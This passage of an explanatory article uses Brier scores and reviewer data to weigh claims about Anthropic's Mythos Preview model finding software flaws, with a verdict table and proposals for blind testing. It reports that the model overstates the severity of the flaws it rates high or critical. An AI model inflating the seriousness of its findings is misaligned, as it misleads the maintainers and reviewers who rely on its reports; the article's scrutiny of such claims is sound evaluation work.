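The *Brier score* measures how good a set of probabilities turned out to be. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the differences and average them:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens but 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

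Suppose two hypothetical readers in April were forecasting what reviewers would decide about any flaw that the model rated high or critical. One trusts Anthropic, gives a 95% chance that the flaw is real, and uses the company's 89% as the chance that it is as serious as the model claims. The other is skeptical and puts those chances at 60% and 50%. All of these probabilities except the 89% are invented. The table shows how the two forecasts scored on the 1,752 flaws with those ratings that reviewers had checked by May.

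| What the readers forecast | Share that reviewers upheld | Trusting reader's score | Skeptical reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw is real | 90.6% | 0.087 | 0.179 |
| The flaw is high or critical | 62.4% | 0.305 | 0.250 |

The trusting reader did much better than the skeptic at judging whether the flaws were real, but worse at judging how serious they were. Their average scores over both questions are almost the same (0.20 and 0.21), so reporting only the averages would hide this difference, which is the only interesting result. On severity, the skeptic did nearly as well as the best forecast that gives every flaw the same probability, which would have been 62.4% and scored 0.235.

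### A verdict for each claim

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model found thousands of serious, unknown flaws (Anthropic) | Probably true, even by the maintainers' stricter ratings |
| Anthropic left out key data (Khlaaf) | True in April and partly fixed since, but there is still no false-positive rate for the full list of candidates |
| Most reported flaws are not real bugs | Probably false, with a probability of about 8–18% |
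| The model overstates severity (Garrity) | True on average |
| It is no better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier) | Unproven either way, though it is clearly better than earlier models at exploiting them |
| The announcement was mainly marketing (Stenberg, Schneier) | Unproven as a claim about motives, and false if it means that the ability was invented |

The marketing claim is as hard to settle as it was for GPT-2. Anthropic gained a lot of publicity, but it also kept a valuable product from most customers and gave away credits. A company could do both sincerely and still enjoy the attention.

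Anthropic's original claim that it had found flaws in *every* major operating system and web browser also remains partly unresolved, because the ledger covers open-source software and some of the most widely used systems are closed. Anthropic takes the ledger's commitment dates from its own records and warns that each may be earlier than the date when it computed or published the fingerprint. An outsider would need a saved copy of the page to prove when a fingerprint became public.

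To find out whether Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than an older model, someone would have to run both on the same code with the same budget, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It would be easier to estimate the share of real flaws among the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms have not reviewed. People whom Anthropic doesn't pay could pick 200 at random, check them, and estimate the share to within about seven percentage points.
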